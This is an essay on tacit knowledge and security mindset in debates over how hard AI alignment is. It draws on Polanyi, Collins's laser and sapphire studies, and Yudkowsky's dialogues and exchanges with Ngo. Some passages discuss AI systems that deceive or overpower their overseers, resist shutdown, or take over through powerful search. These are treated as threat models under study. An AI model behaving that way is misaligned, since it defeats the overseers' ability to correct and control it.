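# Tacit Intuition and the Security Mindset in Disagreements over AI Alignment

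## What tacit knowledge is and why it matters to the alignment dispute

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. The problem exists because developers produce a modern AI system's behaviour by adjusting billions of numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on training examples, rather than by writing the behaviour line by line. Good scores on those examples don't guarantee that the network will behave well in other situations. A tax chatbot may only face an odd question, but a system more capable than the people overseeing it could face opportunities to deceive or overpower them, which no training exercise can safely reproduce.

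Researchers disagree about how hard AI alignment is and about who is in a position to judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is extremely hard. In two dialogues from 2017, he argued that seeing such difficulties takes "security mindset", a habit of thought that most people lack and that he cannot fully put into words. Some researchers who train models are more hopeful because they think this work has given them a feel for how networks learn, which theorists who don't train models lack. Critics answer that an intuition nobody else can check should not persuade anyone else.

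All of these people rely on some view of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge a person can use but cannot fully state.

### Polanyi's account

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born physical chemist who worked in Berlin and Manchester before he turned to philosophy. He thought philosophers had described science as a stock of statements and left out the skills needed to use those statements. He made the case at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell".

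*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) models tacit knowing on eyesight. When you move your hand about in front of your face, its image keeps changing in size, shape and colour, yet you see one unchanging hand. You do this by relying on many clues, some at the edge of your visual field, some in the eye muscles and some in the inner ear. If you look at a finger through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, you lose the clues at the edge, and the finger seems to swell as it comes nearer. You never look at the clues themselves. Polanyi says you have a "subsidiary" awareness of them and a "focal" awareness of the hand, and that tacit knowing consists in attending from the clues to the whole they make up.

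Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot say how they do it. Polanyi thought trained judgment works the same way, only with more effort. Medical students, for example, struggle for weeks with lung X-rays before they can make out the true shapes in them. Polanyi also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a "shock syllable" appeared, but they could not identify those syllables when questioned.

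Why not simply work out the rules and write them down? For cycling, somebody has. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side, and the radius r of the curve should vary with the square of the speed v divided by the angle:

r ∝ v²/α

The formula for balancing a bicycle doesn't help a beginner, because nobody can measure an angle, square a speed and set the handlebars in the half second before falling. Polanyi held that such knowledge is useless until the rider knows it tacitly. Paying attention to the details of a skill can also disrupt it. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse his own movements, because he is attending to his fingers instead of attending from them to the music.

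A deeper reason, which applies even to skills with no physical component, is that a rule does not contain instructions for its own use. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) gave the example of school algebra. He pointed out that a pupil who solves equations already knows that x means the same in chalk as in print, that it can stand for anything, that it stands for one thing throughout a given problem, and that a capital X may be something else. You can keep adding to this list, but it becomes a catalogue of every past use of x, and that catalogue does not tell anyone how to use x the next time. Polanyi concluded more generally that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

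If that is right, teachers cannot pass on a skill by description alone. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used cycling and swimming as his standard cases of things "we know but cannot tell", and he thought people learn them through apprenticeship. The learner watches and copies a master, and so picks up rules that the master does not know he follows. The Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* describes this as far more effective than inadequate words combined with trial and error. According to passages of *Personal Knowledge* collected in the London School of Economics guide *Tacit Knowledge*, the apprentice has to surrender "uncritically" to imitation, and a craft that nobody practises for a generation disappears for good. An apprentice who copies uncritically will presumably copy the master's mistakes too. So when a teacher and his pupils share an intuition, their agreement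 is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who reached it separately.

Polanyi was not always clear about how strong his claim was. He called the rules of a skill "unspecifiable", which LSE reads in two ways. On the weak reading, people can follow the rules without having stated them, and may even do worse if they try to state them. On the strong reading, nobody could ever state them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that a person can know how to do something without being able to answer the question "how does one do it?", but that there must be an answer and psychology ought to look for it. Polanyi himself conceded something similar when he assumed that where science or technology still relies on connoisseurs, such as wine tasters, it does so only because nobody has yet managed to replace them with a measurement.

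The weak reading is enough to support someone in the alignment dispute who says "I can see it, but I can't fully explain it". It also allows that a patient outsider, or the same person after ten more years of work, could explain much of what is now tacit.

### Collins and the laser builders

Polanyi argued mostly from familiar examples, whereas Collins observed how tacit knowledge passed, or failed to pass, between laboratories. He studied the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂) laser, a gas laser that ran at a much higher pressure than earlier ones. It is difficult to build because it needs an even electrical discharge through the gas, and a discharge at that pressure normally collapses into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins called "Origin", announced in early 1970 that it had succeeded. The device was small and cheap, and someone who had already built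 the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories where the technique had originated. The case suited him because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had built a working laser.

Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports to hand, though several had tried. People did learn from the literature that such a laser was possible and who had built one. Most British physicists learned this from a short note in *New Scientist*, months before the first journal article. The laboratories that succeeded did so through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff, usually several rounds of them. Whom they visited also mattered.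 People told Collins of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser himself, and both failed.

Even the experts did not know which details counted. A physicist at Origin noticed, thanks only to long experience, that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which everyone had assumed was irrelevant. With the electrodes, people made the opposite mistake. One source laboratory supplied equations for their curved profile and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British group filed the shapes roughly by hand from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked perfectly well.

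It would be easy to read all this as proof that laser building is mysterious. Collins himself later warned against that. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words if somebody made the effort. It stays tacit because they are keeping secrets, or because it does not occur to them that you need telling.
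- Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do and their owners cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists may be able to describe it for them.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals get it by living in that society. The rules of a language are an example, and so is the sense of how to ride a bicycle in traffic.

Most real skills mix all three kinds. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the 2010 book, Collins wrote that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". He added that it feels just like the other kinds to outsiders, who in every case have to spend time with the people who know. He said that a lot of what the laser builders knew was relational. He thought collective knowledge was the only kind that nobody can make explicit, as far as we can now foresee.

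The original interviews support him. The laboratories were competing, and scientists told Collins that they would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing the visitor had not thought to ask. One admitted that articles in the field were written to prove that the authors had done something, while withholding enough to stop readers from doing it too. Later articles gave more detail. One included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check the tolerances. Collins claimed only that nobody he had spoken to had built a TEA laser from published sources alone, not that it was impossible. He also admitted that a new experimental technique was an unusually good place to look for tacit knowledge.

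For alignment, then, it matters which kind of tacit knowledge somebody has in mind. If an intuition about AI risk is relational, its holders could write most of it down with enough effort and the right questions from outsiders, and a failure to do so reflects a lack of effort. If it is collective, outsiders would have to spend a long time among the people who have it to acquire it. (Collins later called the fluency that people can pick up this way, without ever doing the work, "interactional expertise.") A person who has the intuition cannot tell by introspection which kind it is.

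### Polanyi's own theory and its judges

Polanyi had himself been sure of something his colleagues rejected. As a young man he worked on adsorption, in which gas molecules stick to the surface of a solid. In papers from 1914 onward, he proposed that a solid attracts gas molecules with a force that reaches some way out from the surface and depends only on a molecule's position. The gas can therefore build up in a thick, compressed layer. He had not heard of the rival theory that the American chemist Irving Langmuir was developing at about the same time. Langmuir held that the forces reach hardly any distance and that the gas typically forms a layer one molecule deep.

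Langmuir's picture, unlike Polanyi's, fitted the physics of the day, in which the forces between atoms were electrical and one molecule would screen the next from the surface. After emigrating to Germany, Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin before an audience that included Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, but failed to persuade them. By his own account, his career barely survived it. Nobody in 1914 had the physics that would later save the theory. In 1930 Fritz London used quantum mechanics to show that atoms attract each other through forces that other atoms do not screen, and he and Polanyi applied the result to adsorption. Even then, most chemists took many more years to accept the theory.

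When Polanyi told the story in *Science* in 1963, he defended the scientific authority that had led to his theory's rejection, rather than concluding that Einstein and Haber should have trusted him. He argued that scientists have to work from a shared view of how nature behaves and presume that evidence against it is probably mistaken, because otherwise they would spend their lives chasing errors and cranks. A community that works this way will sometimes reject a true theory, as had happened with his own, but he thought this loss was unavoidable.

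So Polanyi, who did most to establish that scientists know more than they can tell, did not think this exempted him from his peers' judgment. His story is only one case, and he told it after his theory had been accepted. People whose theories stayed rejected rarely get to describe them in *Science*. Anyone in a minority on AI risk, whether pessimist or optimist, can fairly cite the adsorption affair as evidence that a consensus of excellent scientists can be wrong for decades. But Polanyi's confidence did not persuade his colleagues, and London's calculation, which any competent physicist could check, did much more to change their minds.

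### Three claims that come as one

People who appeal to tacit knowledge in an argument often make three claims at once: that they cannot state all of what they know, that others cannot learn it by being told, and that others should therefore defer to them. Polanyi's examples and Collins's studies of laboratories give good support to the first two claims, but they do not show that deference follows.

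A cyclist cannot say how she keeps her balance, and nobody will learn to ride by listening to her explain it. Polanyi observed that she may also have an entirely wrong idea of how she does it and still ride without trouble. Her ability to ride is therefore no reason to believe her theory of why bicycles stay upright. The laser builders were in the same position. One of the people Collins quoted had four contradictory theories of how the improved version of the laser worked, so at least three were wrong, even though he was a good person to ask for a laser.

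A defender of expert intuition could object that the cyclist is the wrong comparison, because a researcher who looks at a safety proposal and sees that it will fail is giving a verdict, as a radiologist does. That seems right, and it means that nobody should dismiss a verdict just because the person giving it cannot fully explain it. But patients have reason to trust radiologists because operations and later scans have confirmed a great many of their verdicts. A radiologist with no such record could say "I cannot state it" and "you cannot learn it by being told" just as truthfully, and her patients would have no reason to defer to her. Polanyi set a similar standard for intuition, calling it a "work-a-day skill for scientific guessing with a chance of guessing right".

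Collins later followed a case in which scientists did come to trust a skill they could not yet copy. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has an extraordinarily high "quality factor" (a measure of how long a crystal rings once set vibrating), with figures up to 400 million. Western laboratories, which wanted sapphire for gravitational-wave detectors, got far lower values when they tried to repeat the measurement, and some doubted the Russians. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998 and then hosted one of the Russians, whom Collins called "Checkhov", to work with them for a week.

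They did not get a high reading in either place, but they came away convinced. The leader of the Glasgow team told Collins that Checkhov correctly predicted which small changes to the apparatus would improve the reading and which would make it worse. There was also a general reason to take the Russian figures seriously. Energy leaks out of a vibrating crystal in many ways and hardly ever leaks in, so a clumsy experimenter will get a reading that is too low. In June 1999, after another visit and another week of work, the Glasgow group measured a high value itself. A member of the team then repeated the result at Stanford, using American-grown sapphire and with no Russian present.

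Checkhov could not have written down all that he knew, and the Scots could not have learned it from a letter. This was true both while Western physicists doubted the Moscow group and after they believed it. They came to believe the Russians after seeing them get more things right.

### What Popper meant by falsifiable

Critics of intuition in the alignment debate often call a claim "unfalsifiable", a word that comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he proposed that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity passed this test because it implied that starlight bends by a definite amount near the Sun, and astronomers at the 1919 eclipse could have found that it did not. Popper complained that Alfred Adler's psychology could explain equally well a man who drowns a child and a man who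 dies trying to save one, and so ruled out neither. An unfalsifiable claim may still be true. In arguments about AI, people tend to use "unfalsifiable" more loosely, for a claim that no *obtainable* observation would count against.

Popper's test applies to statements. Nobody can falsify a skill, but a skilled person's statements can be tested like anyone else's. Applying the test is not always simple, and Polanyi denied that there are firm rules for deciding when a result has refuted a theory. The Glasgow team faced this difficulty with a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left them, which was supposed to give a high reading. They spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging the crystal without getting one. When they wrote to tell him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarked that in research on the paranormal, people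 would take such a sequence almost as disproof. The Glasgow physicists accepted the excuse and kept going. They could reasonably do so because they still knew from the Russian claim what they should see if they hung a good crystal properly, and a few months later they saw it.

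## The case that alignment's difficulty is visible only to a trained eye

The Glasgow physicists could check Checkhov's judgment against a ringing crystal, but nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's against an AI far more capable than people. He thinks that by the time anyone can, it will be too late to use the answer. So he argues from computer security, where break-ins show designers that they were wrong. He says that some people in that field notice weaknesses that equally intelligent colleagues miss, and that seeing how hard alignment is takes the same ability.

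### How security people look at things

Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to send in with your address so that the company could mail you some. The friend was surprised that you could get ants by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anybody you named. He reacted similarly to SmartWater, a liquid that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

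Schneier argued that engineers learn to think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. One of his examples came from a student who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving only her last name. Most owners would be pleased that it was so easy, but someone with the security mindset wonders who else could drive off in the car. Whether the dealership's insurance would cover the loss is a question for ordinary expertise, which people can apply only once they have noticed the problem.

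The security specialist Bruce Schneier suspected that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than the security mindset. Colin Percival, another security specialist, replied in *Security is Mathematics* that universities have successfully trained people to think this way for centuries.

The Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten was interested in the tube of unwanted ants because it does little harm. In CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), he described companies that sent email from a "do not reply" address at a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive all the replies and bounced messages, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this by thinking hard about what might end up at that address, or by deciding that mail shouldn't go to a domain they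 didn't control, even if they could think of no harm in it. The second approach doesn't require anyone to be clever enough to foresee the trouble.

### Seven keys and a hash

Felten's point is central to Yudkowsky's account. The first of his two dialogues, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), is a conversation between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet. Coral divides security mindset into two parts. The easier part, "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking them one by one, which many good programmers can do. The harder part is looking for mistakes in your own reasons for believing the system is safe, and then redesigning the system so that you need fewer of those reasons. The division is Yudkowsky's, but Coral insists that security professionals already have both parts in mind, and Felten's advice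 on email supports her claim.

Her main example is a computer that checks passwords. The simplest design keeps a file of everyone's passwords and compares what you type with the entry under your name. An ordinary paranoid realizes that a thief might read the file, so he hides it in a part of the disk protected by special code. Now the system is safe as long as nobody can read that part of the disk. But the special code runs less often than the rest, so it is more likely to contain bugs, and there may be a way to get data off the disk without going through that code.

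Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt the file whenever it checks a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and the thief can try to steal the key. Amber replies that the thief would then have to steal two things instead of one. Coral then asks why not encrypt the key too, and keep going until there are seven keys hidden in seven places. Amber feels this is silly, but she can't say why.

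The reason is that the seven thefts are not independent events. Suppose that a thief has a one in ten chance of finding any particular key. If finding one key told him nothing about the others, his chance of finding all seven would be tiny:

(1/10)⁷ = 1/10,000,000

But a thief who has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a hole that lets him read the disk directly, which makes the other keys easy to get. His real chance of getting everything is therefore close to the chance that such a hole exists, which might be one in ten. Each piece of code added to hide the keys is also another place where there could be a hole.

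A professional would instead design the computer to store only a "hash" of the password, which is the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. When you log in, the computer hashes what you typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the stored hashes can't log in by typing one, because the computer will hash it again and get something different. The designer therefore no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk.

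Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function has a flaw that nobody has made public. She would also add a "salt", a random string that the computer mixes into each password before hashing it. Two people who both chose "rainbow" then have different hashes, so the thief can't look up the answers in a ready-made table and has to attack each password separately. Even then the system isn't completely safe, because a malicious program might read the password from the computer's memory just after you type it. Coral doesn't claim otherwise, but she argues that although the seven keys and the hash address the same threat, only the hash leaves the designer with less to be wrong about.

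Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AI. He recalls discussing how to stop an AI from improving itself too far overnight, with no human watching. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to gain power that fast. Yudkowsky answered that the designer shouldn't have to guess. The system should measure its own improvement and stop after a fixed amount until a programmer approves, so that the safeguard works whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. Similarly, he would rather limit an AI to methods its operators have approved than give it a list of forbidden ones, because the people writing the list may not think of everything that belongs on it.

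This explains why he may reject an alignment proposal without being able to say how it will fail, which often frustrates the people who bring him proposals. He thinks a design is already wrong if the AI is searching for ways to hurt you and only barriers stand in its way, however good those barriers look.

Coral can be scornful about the seven keys because cryptographers have given her something better, the hash. But nobody has found an equivalent for alignment. MIRI's revised version of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, reports one attempt. The institute looked for a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down, neither resisting nor trying to get itself shut down, and did not find one. Yudkowsky takes this failure as evidence that the problem is hard. It also means that a person can be right to distrust an assumption and still have nothing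 to put in its place.

### Why it doesn't take an enemy

Computer security deals with thieves and spies, but nobody is trying to break into a neural network during training. In MIRI's dialogue, Coral answers that the enemy matters less than the search, and she uses some arithmetic to make the point.

Imagine a program that takes in one kilobyte of data at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, and each bit is either 0 or 1, so the number of possible inputs is

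2⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10²⁴⁰⁰

Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of these inputs make the program misbehave. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but as a share of all the inputs it is almost nothing:

10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

If the program receives a billion (10⁹) random inputs every second, you would expect to wait about 10²²⁹¹ seconds for the first failure. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Testers who feed the program random data will never see it fail, and neither will customers whose use of it is unrelated to the flaw. Yet someone who understands the code may find a bad input fairly quickly, because he works out which inputs would do what he wants instead of trying them at random.

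A human attacker matters because they select inputs for their effects. Any process that goes through many possibilities and keeps whatever scores best does the same. This is why Coral, in the second dialogue, speaks of "external or internal" optimization pressures. Training a neural network is a search of this kind, and so is a capable AI's search for a plan. If some bizarre plan scores higher than the one the AI's designers had in mind, a strong enough search will tend to find it, even if nobody wishes them harm.

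The arithmetic shows that a clean record in ordinary use tells you very little about how a system will behave under a powerful search, but it doesn't show that the search will succeed. The attacker succeeds because the bad inputs have a pattern he can reason about. If they were scattered without a pattern, his intelligence would hardly help him, which is why the one-way hash works. Nobody knows a much better way to find a matching password than to keep guessing. Whether a given AI has flaws with such a pattern is a separate question, and some researchers, such as Quintin Pope, deny that computer security is a good guide to neural networks.

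Companies learn about holes in their software when someone breaks in, and then fix them. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that humanity could probably solve alignment too, given a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. People can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but he expects some of the worst problems to appear only in stronger ones. If he is right, experiments won't reveal every flaw in time, and somebody has to find the rest in advance by examining the reasons for thinking the design is safe. His position therefore depends on whether anyone can do this, and on how many people can.

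### A skill its owner cannot teach

Coral thinks very few people can learn security mindset from an explanation. She warns Amber early on that it is "not entirely effable", and says the Internet would look very different if she could turn people into good security designers by giving them a handful of maxims. She compares herself to a mathematician explaining why one route to a proof looks more promising than another. A listener can follow every word of that explanation without becoming a mathematician.

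Amber says she is skeptical of an ineffable ability that some people have and others don't. Coral answers that many professions have something like it. Some children pick up programming at five by glancing through a page of simple programs, while some adults of 25 struggle with the basics, and the five-year-old has no secret to pass on. Practice helps a great deal, but Coral suspects that some people lack the starting point. She describes amateurs who invent a terrible cipher that combines the message with a repeated password. When asked to imagine what could go wrong, they say that someone might lose the password, and the data would be gone forever because the cipher is so strong. They can't take the point of view of someone who wants the cipher to break.

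When Amber asks how a person could train the deeper skill, Coral struggles to answer. She knows of exercises for ordinary paranoia, such as a professor's exam that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that the students had to find a way to cheat. For the deeper skill, she can only offer what she calls a screwy piece of advice, which is to write down the story of why your system is safe, break it down into plain factual statements, and ask yourself whether you believe each of them. Words like "enough" and "too hard" are not allowed, because they let you assume what you hope will happen.

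Amber starts with "the password is too hard to guess". After several failed attempts, Coral supplies the kind of thing she was after. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy (meaning that it is as hard to guess as a random choice among 2⁵⁰ possibilities), and no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses. Since 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, such an attacker would have less than one chance in a thousand. But why believe in the limit of a trillion? Coral breaks it down again. The system rejects guesses less than one second apart, the attacker gives up within a month, and he has fewer than 300,000 connections running at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so he can make at most

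2.6 million × 300,000 ≈ 780 billion guesses

Coral doubts that this exercise teaches the deeper skill ("Maaaybe?"), but it seems better than she thinks. Once the assumptions are written out, a reader needs to know only a little about passwords to see that they only cover guesses made through the login page. A thief who has stolen the file of hashes can test guesses on his own computers, where the one-second limit doesn't apply. So at least part of the skill looks like what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words if they made the effort. But the exercise doesn't show that Amber could have invented the hash, and Yudkowsky's claim about rare talent is mostly about that kind of step.

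The second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about a project leader who lacks the talent. Amber has invested in a company building drones to fly around poor countries buying and selling goods, and she worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money. The project's leader, Mr. Topaz, tells her that of course nobody is going to program the drones to give money to just anyone. Coral thinks this answer is damning because he is describing how the system behaves if everything goes as he intends.

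Amber protests that Mr. Topaz is very bright and has made real advances in drone technology. Coral replies that security mindset seems to be a separate talent from general intelligence, and even from programming skill, and that no level of genius guarantees even ordinary paranoia. A smart person who lacks it can get by on a familiar kind of project by copying experts, but there is nothing to copy on an entirely new kind. Coral therefore thinks someone with the full skill has to be in charge of such a project from the start. She doesn't think an outside adviser would be enough, because the adviser would have to win an argument for every change.

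The "logistic curve" in the title is Coral's reason for not bothering with small improvements. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at a million to one. If some tactful advice improved those odds fivefold, his chances would rise from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same improvement would take a project with a 15% chance of success to about 47%. Yudkowsky seems to have certain AI companies in mind, and he might think, for the same reason, that a little safety advice does them hardly any good.

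Coral's main evidence that the skill is so rare is the state of the Internet. Many websites require a mixture of capitals, numbers and punctuation, so they accept "Password1!" and reject "correct horse battery staple", which is much harder to guess. She concludes that the people who ran those companies had nobody near them with both the knowledge and the standing to object. One reader of the dialogue, who had worked in fraud prevention, suggested instead that companies lose a small part of their revenue to fraud each year and may sensibly decide that better security isn't worth the price. Coral herself accepts that it is often right to ship software first and fix the bugs later if it can't do much damage. Bad security therefore shows that skilled people were not in charge, but it doesn't show whether that was because they are scarce or because companies didn't want to pay for them. It is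 even weaker evidence that the skill is inborn.

Amber also asks how Coral knows that she is one of the rare people who have the security mindset. Coral responds by warning timid readers not to underrate themselves, which may be good advice but doesn't answer the question.

### The missing homework

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of typed conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who thought alignment might turn out to be much easier than Yudkowsky expected. In the first conversation, they spent hours on "consequentialism", by which Yudkowsky means choosing actions by searching for ones that lead to a particular result.

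Ngo suggested an AI that makes excellent plans but only writes them down for people to read. Yudkowsky did not think this removed the danger. He asked Ngo to imagine, instead of a mind, a malfunctioning time machine that prints whatever instructions will in fact result in more paperclips. If following the instructions would kill you, it hardly matters whether a machine acts on them or you type them in yourself. In his view, the danger comes from the strength of the search for plans that work. He granted that an AI might be somewhat safer if it planned only for imaginary situations, but someone could remove that protection by giving it the real situation.

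Yudkowsky felt that Ngo ought to be able to see this without an explanation. He cited the physicist Richard Feynman's story about students in Brazil who had learned that light becomes polarized when it reflects off "a medium with an index", but had not realized that this applied to sunlight reflecting off water. Yudkowsky thought that people who hear about consequentialism likewise learn a definition and then fail to recognize examples of it. He also compared them to inventors of perpetual motion machines. If you persuade an inventor that his first design can't work, he comes back with a more complicated one, until eventually the design is too complicated for him to follow the explanation of what is wrong with it.

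Yudkowsky thought people could acquire this intuition through practice. He compared it to learning arithmetic, where some children see that 1 + 2 equals 2 + 1 and understand at once that this holds for all numbers, while others need to see it again with apples and then with money. He remembered being young enough to think there might be some clever way of adding 3 to 5 and getting 7. He had understood what a powerful search is only after working through three cases: human intelligence, biological evolution and a time-travel story he was writing. He believed he had extra mathematical talent in this area, so other people would need more exercises than he had. But he told Ngo, "I have not figured out the homework exercises."

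One exercise Yudkowsky suggested was to try to design an AI that lets you press its off switch without trying to make you press it, and to watch each attempt fail. Another, which came up in his next conversation with Ngo, was to look at someone's inconsistent choices and work out how to take money from them repeatedly. In his experience, people who do an exercise like the one with the off switch wrongly conclude that they should build an AI that doesn't use the mathematics in the exercise. He said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed".

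By this point Yudkowsky was asking for deference as well as patience. He said that if someone told *him* that some homework would change his mind, he would save time by changing it immediately, and he complained that other people insist on learning things the hard way. His argument for deference was that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will underestimate how hard it is to build an AI with one and not the other. An AI that drives red cars well can nearly drive blue ones, and he thought that being good at science and being good at taking over the world overlap in a similar way. On this argument, people who know that they don't understand intelligence should expect to become more worried as they learn about it.

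Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also produce the opposite mistake, because we tend to lump human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. His argument then seems to support neither conclusion, because a person who doesn't know the mechanism can't tell which of the two mistakes he is making. In a later exchange, Ngo added that his own experience counted against Yudkowsky's argument. He had once found it fairly convincing that AI would take off suddenly because human intelligence had, but he believed this less after studying how humans came to differ from chimpanzees.

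In the same exchange, Yudkowsky came closest to Polanyi's account of how knowledge is passed on. He said China spends huge sums on universities and journals but gets little real science in return, because real science passes "in rare lineages and apprenticeships" from one scientist to the next. He called this his personal model of how science works and offered no data for it. If alignment is like that, even a very good textbook would not teach people to do it.

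But Yudkowsky could have put some of what he left unsaid into words. He told Ngo that his views rested partly on specific ideas about how to build highly capable AI. He didn't want to reveal them, because they would help people build something dangerous if they were right and would make a bad argument if they were wrong. That position is reasonable, but it means that outsiders who find his case incomplete are missing at least two things, the insight he can't put into words and the information he won't share, and they can't tell how much of the gap is due to each.

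### Knowing what cannot work

Some readers of these conversations recognized what Yudkowsky was describing. They too felt that certain theories have a quality that lets them apply to cases their inventors hadn't considered, and that people can learn to spot this quality but most haven't. They found it just as hard to explain. The best advice anyone offered was to study some physics and economics and then look for applications unlike those in the textbook. The readers' agreement suggests that he is describing a real experience, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since some of them had been reading him for years.

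A sympathetic reconstruction of his writings calls this "deep knowledge". It is a causal explanation that packs so much into so few words that it rules out whole classes of hypotheses before anyone examines them one by one. The standard example is thermodynamics. A physicist given plans for a perpetual motion machine doesn't need to study the gears, because she knows that no arrangement of gears will work.

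Yudkowsky had made a similar distinction in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might improve. One of his examples was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. You can extend the curve for a few more years without knowing what causes it. But the pace presumably depends partly on how fast human engineers think, so the curve isn't a reliable guide to a period when AIs design the chips. Only someone who knows the cause can tell when the curve will stop holding, and even he may have no idea what the new curve will look like.

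So this kind of knowledge is much more useful for recognizing that a proposal won't work than for predicting what will happen. That would explain much of the friction in the alignment debate, where Ngo kept asking what Yudkowsky's theory had predicted in advance, while Yudkowsky mostly used it to reject proposals. It would also explain why he isn't impressed when someone repairs a proposal he has criticized, since he thinks the repair adds a part without fixing the underlying flaw.

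Another of his examples was Einstein, who he said reached general relativity largely from an armchair, by asking what kind of law would fit with the laws physicists already had. There is a lot of truth in this, since no one could have found the theory by trying equations at random, and Einstein knew enough physics to see roughly where to look. But he still spent more than a year on a wrong version, and he realized his mistake partly because his calculations did not match the observed orbit of Mercury.

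Physicists were justified in dismissing perpetual motion machines because they had a precise theory and a great many measurements that agreed with it. Yudkowsky does not claim to have that kind of support for his view of alignment. He told Ngo that if alignment were a matter of thermodynamics, they wouldn't be having the debate, and that without a detailed theory and a record of correct predictions, he could only say how things looked to him and stay alert for a surprise. This position is more modest than the comparison with perpetual motion suggests, and it is the one his evidence can support.

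### A field that cannot recognize progress

He is much less modest in judging other researchers. At the end of MIRI's revised *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people who want to build powerful AI put less effort into looking for technical flaws than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. He says AI safety has filled up with people who pick problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He also says the field has no "recognition function", meaning it couldn't recognize real progress if it happened, and that a billion dollars of new funding would mostly produce noise.

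Yudkowsky writes that in the worlds that survive, key people look for the holes in their own plans, rather than thinking it is their job to propose solutions and somebody else's to prove them wrong. This extends Coral's complaint about Mr. Topaz to a whole profession. Normally, if most researchers in a field think a problem is manageable, an outsider has some reason to believe them. But if most of them can't see the difficulty, they would call the problem manageable whether or not it was, so their agreement would not be evidence either way.

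That step is valid, but it depends on the premise that they can't see the difficulty, and Yudkowsky's support for this premise is largely that they disagree with him about it. Coral was in a better position, because when she told Amber that a system would fail, Amber could wait to see whether somebody broke into it.

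## The case that training models teaches what theory cannot

People who train AI models can find out that they were wrong without waiting for a break-in. A researcher who thinks a change to the training data will stop a model from lying can make the change, train the model again and count the lies. Many who work this way say it has given them a feel for models that theorists lack. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had not figured out the homework exercises for his own intuition, but these researchers believe that training models has served as the exercises for theirs for years.

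People who argue that training models teaches what theory cannot are making two claims, which are easy to confuse. The first is that experiments reveal things about AI that nobody could have worked out by thinking. The second is that people who run many experiments become good judges of questions their experiments haven't tested. There is far more evidence for the first claim.

### Anthropic against the armchair

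Anthropic made an early case for this position in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published soon after it began releasing its Claude models. The company argued that there are too many possible AI systems, and too many ways for them to fail, for anyone to explore "from the armchair alone". Someone who tries will probably worry about problems that never arise and miss large ones that do.

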